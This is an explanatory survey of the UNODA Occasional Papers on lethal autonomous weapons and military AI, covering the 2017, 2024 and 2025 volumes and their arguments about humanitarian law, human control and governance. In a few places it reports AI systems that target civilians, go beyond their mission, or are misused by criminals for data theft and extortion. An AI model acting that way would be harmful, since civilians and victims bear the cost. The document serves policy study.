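# The UNODA Occasional Papers on autonomous weapons and military AI

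## What are the UNODA Occasional Papers, and which of them concern AI?

The UNODA Occasional Papers are a numbered series of booklets on arms control from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The series began in 1999 and had reached No. 47 by February 2026. Four issues deal mainly with artificial intelligence, and three of these are works of analysis. No. 30 (November 2017) is about lethal autonomous weapons, No. 42 (June 2024) is about AI in the military domain, and No. 45 (July 2025) is about the misuse of civilian AI. "AI in the military domain" is the UN's phrase for all military uses of AI, including logistics and intelligence as well as weapons. The fourth issue, No. 43 (December 2024), is a collection of science fiction by young writers.

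### UNODA, the weapons convention and the law of armed conflict

UNODA is the part of the UN Secretariat that supports disarmament talks. It has its headquarters in New York and smaller offices elsewhere, including Geneva, where most of the talks on autonomous weapons take place. According to its Disarmament Yearbook for 2024, UNODA keeps databases of what states report about their arms transfers and military budgets, trains diplomats, runs youth programmes and publishes a good deal. States, not UNODA, make the rules, by negotiating treaties and adopting resolutions. Rebecca Jovin, a UNODA official, counts some 28 treaties that eliminate or regulate weapons, and describes the office's role in *From Disarmament to Rearmament* as supporting norm-setting.

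The most relevant treaty is the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which bans or restricts particular weapons such as blinding lasers and booby traps. It is a framework convention, with general provisions in the main text and separate protocols on types of weapon, and the parties can add a protocol when a new type worries them. Since 2014 they have used the CCW to discuss lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), broadly weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. States have no agreed definition of LAWS. In *Perspectives on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which UNODA (2017) published as No. 30, Amandeep Gill, the Indian ambassador who chaired the first formal talks, described the CCW as "ideally suited" to the subject because of its flexibility and its roots in the law of armed conflict.

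The talks were informal from 2014 to 2016. A French representative chaired the 2014 meeting, and German representatives chaired the next two. In December 2016 the parties decided to set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS, open to all of them. The GGE decides by consensus, so a single state can hold up a result. It first met in Geneva from 13 to 17 November 2017, and UNODA published No. 30 shortly before that session for delegates to read.

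Much of the argument about LAWS concerns three rules of international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, describes them in UNODA Occasional Paper No. 30 as duties of the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack.

The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilian objects, and combatants from civilians. They must also spare combatants who are out of the fight, such as those who have surrendered. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian casualties and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The law therefore permits some foreseen harm to civilians, but it gives no formula for weighing that harm against the military advantage. Under the rules on precautions, an attacker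 must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the harm would be disproportionate.

A commander who orders a strike on a munitions depot has to be satisfied that the building is a depot, and has to weigh the probable deaths in the houses beside it against the military gain from destroying it. If a column of refugees then stops outside, the commander may have to call the strike off. These judgements rest on facts that can change between the order and the impact. A weapon that searches for its own targets over a wide area for hours lengthens that interval, and the person who launched it may not know where or when it will strike.

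### How the series works

The first issue, in July 1999, explained why South Africa had given up its nuclear weapons. UNODA was then the UN Department for Disarmament Affairs, and the eleven issues of its *DDA occasional papers* mostly recorded events, including a symposium on nuclear doctrines, a UN–China conference in Beijing and several panel discussions in New York. The department took its present name in 2007 and kept the old numbering, so the first issue from UNODA, that same year, was No. 12. The UN's online library has since put the new name on the old issues too, and lists the record of the Beijing conference, *A Disarmament Agenda for the 21st Century* (2002), as No. 6 of the UNODA Occasional Papers.

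UNODA calls the papers "biannual" in a list of its publications and in its *United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2012), but "ad hoc" in the front matter of No. 30. Both descriptions are defensible. Forty-seven issues in a little under 27 years averages almost two a year, but the gaps are uneven: no issue is dated 2003 or 2005, two came out in October 2016, and a year and a half separates No. 26 from No. 27.

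UNODA intends the series for people concerned with disarmament in government, civil society and academia. The full catalogue is available free online in UNODA's *Publications Library*. Anyone may reprint material from the papers without permission if the credit line reads "Reprinted from UNODA Occasional Papers" and gives the issue number. UNODA requests an email about the reprint but does not require one.

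The series has shifted over the years from conference proceedings towards purpose-written studies. The standing description of the series in No. 30 still covers edited papers or statements from meetings, seminars and lectures. By No. 42, the description lists papers on topical issues first and statements second, and UNODA's own list now opens with "independently commissioned papers". The papers themselves seem to have changed before the description did. The United Nations' *Disarmament* catalogue describes No. 21 (December 2011) as a study of end-use controls, the checks on where exported arms end up, and No. 32 (2018) summarises research by RAND Europe and the University of Manchester on arms trafficking on the dark web.

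The older form has not disappeared. No. 42, *Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Unal and Richard, 2024), draws partly on a conference that UNODA and the Republic of Korea held in Geneva in December 2023, with around 150 participants. It also draws on desk research and a literature review.

### Whose views the papers carry

An Occasional Paper can't be cited as "the UN's position", even though it has a UN emblem on its cover. According to the disclaimer in No. 30, the volume contains the authors' own opinions, which do "not necessarily reflect" the views of the UN or its member states. The disclaimer in No. 42 is stricter. It omits "necessarily" and states that the views are "solely of the authors" and do not reflect the positions of UNODA or of the Republic of Korea, whose foreign ministry paid for the research.

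The stricter wording is appropriate because readers could reasonably mistake the paper for office policy. When it came out, Beyza Unal was head of UNODA's Science, Technology and International Security Unit and Ulysse Richard was a consultant there, and UNODA colleagues reviewed the text. In its Yearbook, UNODA attributes the argument of No. 42 to "the authors" rather than to the office.

The reprint terms require a credit line that names UNODA and the series but no author, so a passage reprinted without its disclaimer can look like official UN text. The General Assembly mandates the publication of the series, but that does not mean it endorses the contents. States do not vote on the contents of an Occasional Paper, whereas they do vote on General Assembly resolutions and have to agree to the reports of the GGE.

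Davison's chapter in No. 30 contains a clear definition of LAWS, but it is the working definition of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Izumi Nakamitsu, UNODA's head, notes in the foreword that each contributor uses his or her own definition, and Gill warns in the introduction that the volume cannot claim to represent the views of member states fully. Quoting Davison's definition as the UN's would imply an agreement that member states have never reached. An accurate attribution would be "Davison, in a UNODA Occasional Paper".

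Nakamitsu signed the foreword to No. 30 as Under-Secretary-General and High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, so it is reasonable to cite it as the statement of a senior UN official, but not as a position of the member states.

### The AI volumes

AI takes up a small part of the series. A rough sorting by main subject, based on UNODA's titles and summaries, puts six of the twenty issues from No. 22 to No. 41 under conventional arms, four under nuclear weapons, two under military spending, two under disarmament education and training, five under the disarmament institutions or disarmament in general, and one, No. 30, under autonomous weapons. A few could go under another heading, but AI would not be a main theme before 2024 however they were sorted.

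Of the four issues published between June 2024 and July 2025, three are about AI. The exception is No. 44, *Empowering You(th)* (2025), which contains ten short pieces by former participants in UNODA's youth programmes. One piece, by Brandon Mata Aguilar, discusses AI among the emerging technologies that could affect nuclear weapons, but AI is otherwise marginal to the volume. The series returned to older concerns with its two issues of early 2026. No. 46 is *The Biological Weapons Convention at 50* (2026), and No. 47, *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), is about the decision rule that the GGE also uses. No. 47 was still the newest issue in UNODA's catalogue in March 2026.

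No. 43, *Youth and Peace in the Age of AI* (2024), is a collection of fiction, though its title makes it the paper most easily miscounted as a policy study. It contains the winning entries from a contest that UNODA ran with the Republic of Korea, in which people aged 13 to 29 imagined the year 2145, with AI built into armed forces everywhere. The jury picked five stories and three webtoons (comics for reading on a screen) from 236 submissions. In the first-prize story, by Jord Nguyen of Viet Nam, evenly matched national defence systems escalate to missile strikes within three hours because each calculates that striking first gives it the best odds. Machine-speed escalation is also a serious concern in the policy debate, but the volume contains no evidence about it and is not a research source.

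No. 45 is a handbook for AI practitioners. In *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security*, Boulanin, Ovink and Palayer (2025) explain how researchers can assess and reduce the risk that others will misuse their civilian work. The handbook came out of teaching materials that UNODA and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) had been testing with practitioners since early 2023. The European Union funded this joint initiative through a Council decision of November 2022, which SIPRI cites.

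| Issue | Date | Authors | Funder | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 30 | November 2017 | Neil Davison, Paul Scharre, Ronald Arkin, Karolina Zawieska, Ajey Lele | None stated | LAWS, from five professional perspectives |
| No. 42 | June 2024 | Unal and Richard | Republic of Korea | Risks and governance of AI in the military domain |
| No. 43 | December 2024 | Eight contest winners | Republic of Korea (for the contest) | Fiction about military AI in 2145 |
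| No. 45 | July 2025 | Boulanin and colleagues | European Union (for the joint initiative with SIPRI) | Diversion and misuse of civilian AI |

People often confuse these papers with the publications of UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, because UNODA and UNIDIR have similar names, belong to the UN and write about the same subjects. UNIDIR is a separate research institute with its own staff and publications, and UNODA's *Publications* page lists it in the menu of disarmament bodies, separately from UNODA's own series. UNIDIR publishes a considerable amount on AI, which is one of its listed focus areas, and has a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security.

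The Occasional Papers can overlap closely with other organizations' reports. In July 2025, the month No. 45 was published, UNIDIR (2025) issued its own report on military AI and its implications for international peace and security, a subject much closer to that of No. 42. The acknowledgements of No. 42 also list three UNIDIR experts for their contributions to the Geneva conference. SIPRI, which is not a UN body, has published a separate report from the joint initiative behind No. 45. The series number on the cover is the surest way to identify an Occasional Paper.

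## What did the 2017 volume on lethal autonomous weapons argue?

The five chapters of No. 30 lead to no joint conclusion, and on some points the authors contradict one another.

In the foreword to the UNODA volume, Izumi Nakamitsu writes that by 2017 there was no technical barrier to deploying LAWS. Armed forces already used autonomous systems in limited settings such as the open seas, generally far from civilians. The barrier to using them against people, or near civilians, was arguably normative. Nakamitsu saw an "emergent consensus" in the CCW talks that people should not entirely delegate selecting and attacking targets to machines. That wording leaves room for partial delegation, and much of the volume discusses how much is acceptable.

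Amandeep Gill, who chaired the GGE, calls the volume "a toolkit" for policymakers. Gill wanted the GGE to get an accurate picture of the technology and its military uses, and to agree on what terms such as "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgement" mean, before discussing policy options.

### Legal duties and human control

Neil Davison, the Red Cross adviser, defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon system that can select and attack targets without human intervention, where selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking. The definition is deliberately broad, covering missile defences, some torpedoes and some sentry guns already in service, without presupposing that any of them is unlawful.

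Davison argues that the IHL rules on attacks bind people, who cannot transfer their duties or their accountability to a machine. They must therefore remain able to make the judgements the law requires whenever they use a weapon, even one that selects its own targets. Davison concludes that some human control will always be necessary, and that IHL therefore limits how much autonomy a weapon may have.

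People can exercise this control at three stages. During development, engineers design the weapon and test it in realistic conditions, and the armed forces write limits on its use into their instructions. At activation, a commander or operator decides to use the weapon for a particular purpose, and must know enough about the weapon and the civilians nearby to expect a lawful result. During operation, while the weapon selects and attacks targets, someone may supervise it and call off an attack. Operators of some counter-rocket systems, for example, can check an incoming projectile on a screen and cancel the interception.

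Davison lists seven operational parameters, most of which people set during development, with some left for activation:

- the task
- the type of target
- the type of force and munitions
- the environment
- the weapon's mobility
- the time frame of its operation
- the level of human supervision and the ability to intervene

Tight limits on a weapon's targets, and on where and when it may fire, reduce the need for someone to watch it. If those limits and the weapon's technical performance are not enough to ensure a lawful attack, a person must still be able to step in.

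The weapon must also be predictable and reliable. Predictability is knowledge of how it will function in given circumstances and what effects will follow, while reliability is knowledge of how consistently it will function as intended. For example, a gun that fires every time at any warm object of a certain size is reliable, but its effects are unpredictable if nobody knows what will walk past it.

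Davison compares two weapons to show how the parameters affect predictability. His comparison covers all of them except force and munitions.

| Parameter | Existing missile or rocket defence | Wide-area weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Task | One | Several, or changing |
| Type of target | One specific type | Different types |
| Environment | Simple | Complex |
| Mobility | Stationary | Searches over a wide area |
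| Time frame | Limited | Long |
| Supervision | Operator can intervene at all times | None |

The operator of the missile defence system knows roughly what it will shoot at and where, and can stop it. A lawyer might consider that system predictable enough. The commander who launches the wide-area weapon would have to foresee every place it might reach, everything it might meet there and any change over the following hours. Software that sets its own goals or adapts in use makes this even harder, and Davison says such systems are arguably "inherently unpredictable".

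Davison argues that because the commander has to judge an attack's lawfulness earlier than usual, those who review the weapon's legality beforehand need very high confidence that it will work as intended in every foreseeable use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires this legal review for new weapons.

Davison argues that autonomous weapons complicate accountability but do not eliminate it. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do with such a weapon. Individual criminal guilt is harder to establish, since a programmer may know nothing about the battlefield where the weapon will be used and a commander may not know when it will fire. But a commander who knowingly launches a weapon whose effects nobody can reasonably predict may be guilty of recklessness.

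Davison leaves it to states to decide how much control is enough, and adds that ethics may call for stricter limits than the law does.

### Crises, escalation and the record of weapons bans

Paul Scharre, a senior fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asks whether autonomous weapons would make wars more likely or harder to stop, and sets legal questions aside. He considers the essential feature of these weapons to be that people have delegated decisions about lethal force to a machine, though he gives no formal definition.

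Scharre's chapter takes its idea of stability from the cold war. A situation is stable if neither side gains by striking first. Crisis stability means avoiding escalation through accident, miscalculation or weak control over one's own forces. Scharre considers it just as important that leaders can end a war once it has started.

Scharre concedes that delegation can increase control. A thermostat makes it more likely that a house will be warm in the morning, and an autonomous weapon might carry out its orders more exactly than a soldier would. But autonomous systems can be "brittle", meaning they perform a task well until the context changes and then fail to adapt.

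Two Soviet officers showed judgment that a machine might lack. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov disregarded satellite warnings of an American missile attack because they did not fit the wider situation. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasili Arkhipov refused to authorize a nuclear torpedo against American ships harassing his submarine, although its commander had ordered the launch. Soldiers learn their commander's intent as well as their orders, so they can depart from an order that no longer serves its purpose. Scharre writes that machines could not understand human intent, "at least given the current state of artificial intelligence".

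These examples show what human judgement can do, but they are weak evidence about how often it helps. Scharre himself gives a counterexample from August 1940, when German bomber crews strayed off course in the dark and hit London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and the Blitz followed.

The argument about scale is stronger, because it does not assume that people are wise. A confused crew might bomb one wrong target, but a faulty or hacked autonomous weapon might keep attacking until it ran out of ammunition. Every other weapon with the same software could fail in the same way at the same time. If the weapons were underwater and out of contact, leaders who had agreed to stop fighting might be unable to recall them.

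Scharre also worries that if both sides used autonomous weapons to attack, the fighting could move faster than humans can make decisions, even with people nominally in charge. But he thinks defensive autonomy, which more than 30 countries already used against rockets and missiles, probably helps stability by making a first strike less rewarding.

The second half of the chapter surveys past attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient Indian rules against poisoned weapons to modern nuclear treaties. Scharre finds that fear of retaliation restrains states more than law does. The major powers of the Second World War all had chemical weapons and did not use them against one another, but Japan used them against China, which had none. Bans also work better when few countries can make the weapon, when its military value is small compared with its perceived horror, and when the rule is simple.

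A rule based on technical details can fail to cover the next version of a weapon. The Hague declarations of 1899 prohibited projectiles filled with gas but did not mention canisters, and Germany relied on this omission to defend its first large gas attack, at Ypres. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers instead covers any laser designed specifically to blind people, whatever its technical characteristics. Scharre considers this the better model for banning a weapon in advance.

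States also need to see whether others are complying. Formal inspections are not always necessary, since states can count ships and missile sites by satellite. But a permitted autonomous weapon may differ from a prohibited one only in its software. Two drones could look identical even if only one waits for an operator's approval. A state that cannot check its rival's software may suspect cheating and start a secret programme of its own, as the Soviet Union reportedly did with biological weapons after signing the treaty against them.

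Scharre does not say whether a ban would work. By these criteria, autonomous weapons look hard to ban because the technology is spreading, the military value may be high and compliance is difficult to observe. In 2017, however, few armed forces depended on such weapons for anything but defence, which was one point in a ban's favour.

### Could robots obey the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is the most hopeful of the five. He defines lethal autonomy as the ability to "pull the trigger", or attack a selected target without a person initiating or confirming the choice of target or the attack. Roboticists use "autonomy" to mean only that people have delegated decisions to a machine they programmed beforehand, not that the machine has free will, as a philosopher might assume. Commanders still set the machine's mission, as they would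 for a soldier.

Arkin gives six reasons why robots might one day follow the laws of war better than soldiers do:

- A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold fire when the identity of a target is uncertain.
- Its sensors may become better than human senses on the battlefield.
- It has no fear or anger to distort its decisions.
- Engineers can design it to avoid "scenario fulfilment", the human habit under stress of fitting new information to prior beliefs. Arkin cites this as a suspected factor in the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS *Vincennes* in 1988.
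- It can combine more information from more sources before firing than a person could in the time available.
- In a mixed team it could monitor everyone's conduct and report violations, and its presence alone might deter some.

Several of these advantages do not require autonomy in Arkin's sense. A remotely piloted drone has no life to protect either, and better sensors would also help a human operator. The case for removing the person from the decision rests mainly on the arguments about emotion, bias and speed.

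Arkin developed the "ethical governor", a prototype program that checks a robot's proposed use of force before the robot can fire. It applies prohibitions that programmers derive from IHL and from the rules of engagement, the instructions on when forces may fire. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and a human commander's orders oblige it to attack the target. The governor would therefore block an ordered strike on a vehicle parked at a hospital, as well as an attack on a lawful target that no order covers.

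The governor relies on the robot's sensors, so if they misidentify a farmer as a fighter, no prohibition applies and the strike goes ahead. Arkin concedes that the rules themselves are abstract, that their conditions are open to interpretation, that the actions they call for can be vague, and that they often conflict in particular cases without making clear which should prevail. Proportionality has all of these problems, because a programmer would have to turn "excessive" harm into something a machine can calculate.

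The other projects in Arkin's review are much more modest. The US Naval Postgraduate School worked on undersea vehicles that stay out of forbidden areas while completing a search. Researchers in Bristol tested an ethical software layer on two small humanoid robots, and another group worked on a robot to help care for older people. Arkin describes the field as in the very early stages of basic research and says its possible use in battle is "likely a decade or two away".

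Karolina Zawieska, of Poland's Industrial Research Institute for Automation and Measurements, repeatedly cites Arkin's 2009 book and disputes much of its outlook. Arkin wrote in the book that warfare will continue and that autonomous robots will ultimately take part in it, and he reports in No. 30 that many experts think lethal autonomous robots are inevitable. Zawieska rejects this as determinism. States had not yet decided to deploy such weapons, so they could still ask whether using them is justified at all, as well as how to manage them.

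Zawieska also criticizes the analogy between humans and machines. Zawieska doesn't define autonomy, and calls "machine autonomy" and "machine intelligence" problematic terms because they describe functions radically different from the human processes with similar names. Engineers who speak of "ethical processing" suggest that a person and a program can produce the same ethical result. Zawieska argues that people can debate whether machines could uphold ethics because people have come to see themselves as machines, not because machines have become more human.

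Arkin could answer part of this by pointing out that a civilian survives when a robot holds its fire, whatever we call the robot's reasoning. He says plainly that these systems are not moral agents. Zawieska's chapter contains no evidence that soldiers would behave better than a well-built machine. But Zawieska rejects the idea that people generally behave unethically, and treats ethical conduct as a responsibility they should not hand over just because they sometimes fail at it.

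Zawieska also predicts that weapons promising fewer deaths and war crimes could make war more palatable to those who wage it, by weakening their sense of responsibility for the victims. If so, each attack might be more careful, as Arkin hopes, while the number of wars went up. Neither chapter has data on this, and the six reasons do not address it because they concern conduct once a war has begun. No. 42 later rejected Arkin's argument.

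### The weapons already in service

Ajey Lele, a retired group captain at the Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses in New Delhi, surveys the autonomous weapons that armed forces had in 2017. Lele defines LAWS as weapon systems that identify and attack a target without human intervention, and finds that nearly all those in use are defensive. For example, close-in weapon systems on ships shoot at missiles that have got past the outer defences. Israel's Iron Dome intercepts rockets and shells, the American THAAD intercepts ballistic missiles, and the S-400 is an anti-aircraft system.

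Other machines that people often call killer robots are less autonomous. South Korea's SGR-1 sentry robot could detect targets about 3.5 kilometres away, but a human operator gave the final order to fire. A soldier remotely operated SWORDS, an armed American ground robot. The small Perdix drones flew in swarms of 20 or more and regrouped if some dropped out, but they only navigated autonomously and did not choose targets.

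Israel's Harop, one of the weapons in the survey, fits badly with Lele's conclusion. It can loiter for up to six hours, then home in on radio emissions by itself and destroy their source by crashing into it. That is hard to describe as point defence, and is closer to Davison's wide-area weapon than to Iron Dome. Arkin's list of existing systems is also less reassuring, because it includes cruise missiles and anti-personnel mines. The choice of which systems to count partly determined how defensive the world's autonomous weapons looked in 2017.

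Lele expects LAWS to remain useful to armed forces. He advises militaries to keep the weapons under effective control and to use due diligence when adding them to their doctrines. To his knowledge, nobody had yet designed a weapon that could decide on its own to engage a human target.

### Three technical claims, checked against 2025 and 2026

Scharre's claim that machines cannot understand human intent now looks doubtful as a general statement, because language models draft military plans from written scenarios, and *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) cites work in which they reason strategically through simulated crises. This does not show that a model would depart from an order to serve the order's purpose, as Arkhipov did. Arkin's "decade or two" runs from 2027 to 2037, so it is too early to judge his forecast. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and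 colleagues (2026) gave nine language models 136 scenarios from real conflicts, and the best model's recommendations were lawful in 92.0% of the legal tests. Three small models running on a laptop, the kind of hardware a weapon might have to carry, scored only 31.0% to 38.5%. The researchers ran these tests in early 2026, before the release of today's strongest models, and they compared models with one another, whereas Arkin compared machines with soldiers. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) put three older models through simulated crises, and all of them chose some civilian targets. Methods for measuring whether autonomous weapons can follow ethical norms are also unfinished, since the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2024), had only recently hired seven teams to develop them. Lele's claim faces the strongest contrary evidence. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's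 3 AI drones decide when and how* (2025) describes Ukrainian drones that chose when and how to attack Russian forces, though this is less than choosing whom to attack. According to Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, a Russian drone flew on 6 July 2026 to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia that its operators had picked, chose its exact target there without a pilot, hit a wall and killed three civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop. The drone was most likely aiming at propane tanks, so it is not quite the weapon Lele had in mind, but Kramer notes that developers can also train such systems to recognize a "person".

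## How did the 2024 and 2025 volumes widen the subject?

No. 30 covered weapons that select and attack targets on their own. In 2024, Unal and Richard widened the subject to military uses of AI in general, from ordering spare parts to estimating how many civilians a strike would kill. In 2025, No. 45 extended it to the researchers and companies that develop AI for civilian purposes.

### AI across the armed forces

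The Geneva conference behind No. 42 took place on 4 and 5 December 2023. Its 39 speakers and chairs came from governments, universities, companies and civil society. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule probably made the discussion franker, but when Unal and Richard attribute a claim to "experts" without a footnote, readers who weren't in the room can't tell how many speakers held that view.

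The paper starts with benefits. AI could predict when vehicles will need repair, help monitor a ceasefire, translate during mediation and warn peacekeepers of violence against civilians. Unal and Richard then sort the risks into seven classes:

- faults inherent to the technology, such as malfunction and bias
- convergence with other technologies, such as cyber tools and biotechnology
- strategic risks, such as escalation through misunderstanding
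- problems in how people work with machines, such as trusting their output too readily
- misuse of civilian AI for military or malicious purposes
- legal risks under IHL and human rights law
- ethical risks, such as the dehumanization of conflict

Malfunction includes cases where a system does what its programmers specified but still fails its user. One example in the paper is a self-driving car that takes a longer road to save fuel and makes its passenger late. Other systems fail because conditions differ from those in their training data. Unal and Richard write that nobody can test for every possibility.

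As an example of bias, they describe a target-identification system that mistakes civilians for combatants because its training data were incomplete. They also cite Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab, who found that commercial face-analysis software had error rates of 0.8% for light-skinned men and 34.7% for dark-skinned women. These figures come from civilian products of the late 2010s and don't show how well today's targeting software performs, but they do show that an acceptable average error rate can hide a very high one for a particular group.

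Shortening the time commanders have to decide is a strategic risk. If a warning system mistakes a training flight for an attack and recommends a response within two minutes, the commander has no time to call the other side and check. Unal and Richard argue that the ability to build systems faster than human thought is no reason to automate the decision. They would rather slow the process so that people can check it.

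The seven classes overlap. A biased training set is a technical fault, and it becomes a legal problem once the system helps to choose targets. The paper's diagram gives misuse of civilian AI the same description as convergence, apparently by mistake. Someone reviewing a system can use the list as a set of prompts, but it doesn't rank the risks or estimate their likelihood. Little evidence was available for doing either, and Unal and Richard concede that it was unclear how and on what scale armed forces were using AI in current wars.

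### From intelligence to attack

Unal and Richard borrow the distinction between "upstream" and "downstream" tasks from a UNIDIR study. Upstream tasks come before anyone selects or engages a target, and include weather forecasting, logistics, training and analysis of the area of operations. Downstream tasks include identifying, selecting and engaging the target. The paper's diagram puts estimating collateral damage among the upstream support tasks, although the proportionality rule depends on that estimate.

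Software that scans satellite images for moving forces can warn a headquarters of an attack, and Unal and Richard point out that it can also supply targets. If the software mislabels a line of farm vehicles as an armoured column, an analyst might pass the label on. Planning software could then propose a weapon and a time for a strike, and predict few civilian deaths because it counts the drivers as soldiers. A commander might approve the strike on that basis, and a pilot would drop the bomb.

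In this example, no weapon selected or attacked anything by itself, so the definitions of LAWS in No. 30 would not cover it. But the mistake came from AI, and everyone further along the chain relied on it. Unal and Richard write that experts have paid too little attention to such dependencies, and call for mapping them.

The paper also points out that an autonomous weapon need not use AI. Programmers can give a ship's gun fixed rules, such as to fire at anything above a certain speed on a course towards the ship, and it will select and attack targets without having learned anything from data. States may choose to add AI for other reasons, such as keeping a weapon working when an enemy jams its communications. The paper is not quite consistent on this point, because it also quotes a description of autonomous systems as showing "self-direction, self-learning or emergent behaviour", which hardly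 fits a gun that follows fixed rules.

The difference matters to anyone drafting a treaty, because a ban on AI weapons would not cover the gun and rules for autonomous weapons would not cover the planning software. Unal and Richard therefore advise states to explain where the two subjects overlap and differ, either in papers submitted to the GGE or in the General Assembly's disarmament committee.

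### The dispute over machine compliance

Unal and Richard call the claim that machines may follow IHL better than people "problematic". They attribute it only to "some experts", but Arkin had made that case in No. 30.

They accept that AI may make targeting more precise, but they argue that battlefields are uncertain and a machine may go beyond its original goal. It also acts so fast that an operator has little chance to notice and stop a mistake. They also cite a RAND study's ethical objection that machines lack the moral judgement to justify their actions in a way that respects the victims.

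A defender of the claim could answer that soldiers also shoot the wrong people when they are uncertain. The useful test would be to count unlawful attacks by soldiers and by machines in the same conditions, which No. 42 does not do. Speed is partly a design choice, since engineers can build in a delay, and Unal and Richard themselves suggest a stage at which people can intervene. Arkin never claimed that robots had moral judgement.

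These answers have some force against the technical objections, and better software could weaken those objections further. Unal and Richard report that some experts already see fewer difficulties at sea, where the targets are military and civilians are predictably absent. Their legal argument is stronger. They write that international law is addressed to people, so a person must determine whether an attack is lawful, which is close to Davison's position in 2017. A commander would still have to make that judgement even if a machine's excellent record might help.

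### Who should make the rules?

Unal and Richard set out three governance options and suggest that states could combine them, so that work could continue if one forum failed.

The UN General Assembly could put military AI on its agenda by majority vote, then ask for a report or set up a working group. The Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, had already held an informal meeting on military AI in August 2023. Pakistan submitted a paper for that meeting calling for legal and normative limits. The UN Disarmament Commission was about to discuss emerging technologies, and the parties to existing treaties such as the CCW could take up AI within their own programmes.

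The main argument for this route is that every state can take part, including those that will never build military AI but may suffer from its use. The argument against it is delay. Unal and Richard say that AI is developing faster than governments can agree on guardrails, and the Disarmament Commission failed to agree on any substantive outcome from 1999 to 2017. The Conference on Disarmament also had no agenda item on emerging technologies. Its closest item, on new weapons of mass destruction, was a poor fit for logistics software.

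A new UN agency could consider peaceful and malicious uses of AI together, which would suit a technology that is easily adapted from one to the other. China supported an international institution of this kind in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Other states doubted that one mechanism could cover AI, and some preferred each country to regulate it sector by sector. An agency would also take time to set up, and Unal and Richard say that talks on creating one would still not cover all of AI's military uses. The December 2023 interim report of the UN's advisory body on AI was mainly about civilian technology.

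Outside the UN, the Netherlands and the Republic of Korea launched a call to action at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague in February 2023. It had 57 endorsements by 1 March 2024. REAIM's Global Commission (GC REAIM) was due to begin work in spring 2024 and published its recommendations in *Responsible by Design* (2025). The International Committee of the Red Cross and Kenya's defence ministry were among those who commented on the draft.

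The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same summit. The declaration contains ten measures for states to implement, and 54 states had endorsed it by March 2024. They planned to exchange experience on oversight, accountability and assurance.

Governments that already agree can move quickly this way, and REAIM brings companies and academics into the discussion. But states that dislike the terms can stay away, and those that endorse a declaration take on no legal obligation. Fifty-four states, little more than a quarter of the UN's members, had endorsed the American declaration. The states outside it may include some of those whose rivals most want them to accept limits.

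Unal and Richard's first recommendation is to start a UN mechanism for military AI, because it would include affected states as well as developers. Their employer, UNODA, is a UN office, and their funder, the Republic of Korea, co-led REAIM. If either connection influenced the recommendation, it seems to have been the one to UNODA. The argument about inclusion is still good, though it does not resolve the objection about delay.

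Most of the other recommendations do not depend on the choice of forum. States should test military AI nationally, arrange outside audits, train operators to challenge a machine's output, and help developing countries carry out legal reviews of new weapons. Contracts could require companies to conduct such reviews of their own products, in addition to the state's Article 36 review. That would help where only the developer understands the software, but a company has an interest in passing its own product. Unal and Richard also want AI companies to give governments early access to new models, because the companies lack the secret information needed to test for some national security threats.

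The volumes leave states to decide which risks are acceptable, and say there is a "dire need" to discuss this. They add that states may want legal or normative limits where the consequences for civilians could be catastrophic, but do not specify which uses of AI would meet that description.

### Civilian AI as a source of risk

No. 42 discussed the misuse of civilian AI, and its summary called for early-career researchers to join discussions about it. No. 45 is a handbook for those researchers, and the two papers have people in common. Charles Ovink of UNODA helped review No. 42 before co-writing the handbook, and Vincent Boulanin of SIPRI had contributed to the Geneva conference.

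The handbook is for people who teach or study AI, and for practitioners reading on their own. UNODA chose this audience because, according to its *Supporting AI practitioners in addressing critical risks* (2025), practitioners find it hard to foresee the harm their work might do but are well placed to prevent it. According to *AI risks for international peace and security*, an article from the Indian think tank ORF, the industry's vocabulary disproportionately influences how people discuss risk. A handbook from outside the industry might slightly reduce that influence.

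Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink are concerned with both diversion and misuse by "irresponsible actors". In arms control, diversion generally means that goods reach someone who was not supposed to have them. Their companion report from the project, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (2025), defines misuse as deliberate use that a technology's creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful.

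Their companion report gives one example each from the political, cyber and physical domains. Just before Slovakia's 2023 election, someone released a fake audio recording in which a pro-European candidate seemed to discuss electoral fraud. The candidate lost, though researchers still dispute whether the recording caused the loss. In August 2025, the AI company Anthropic reported that criminals had used its model Claude to choose which data to steal, set ransoms and write threatening notes. Armed forces and armed groups have also turned commercial drones into weapons.

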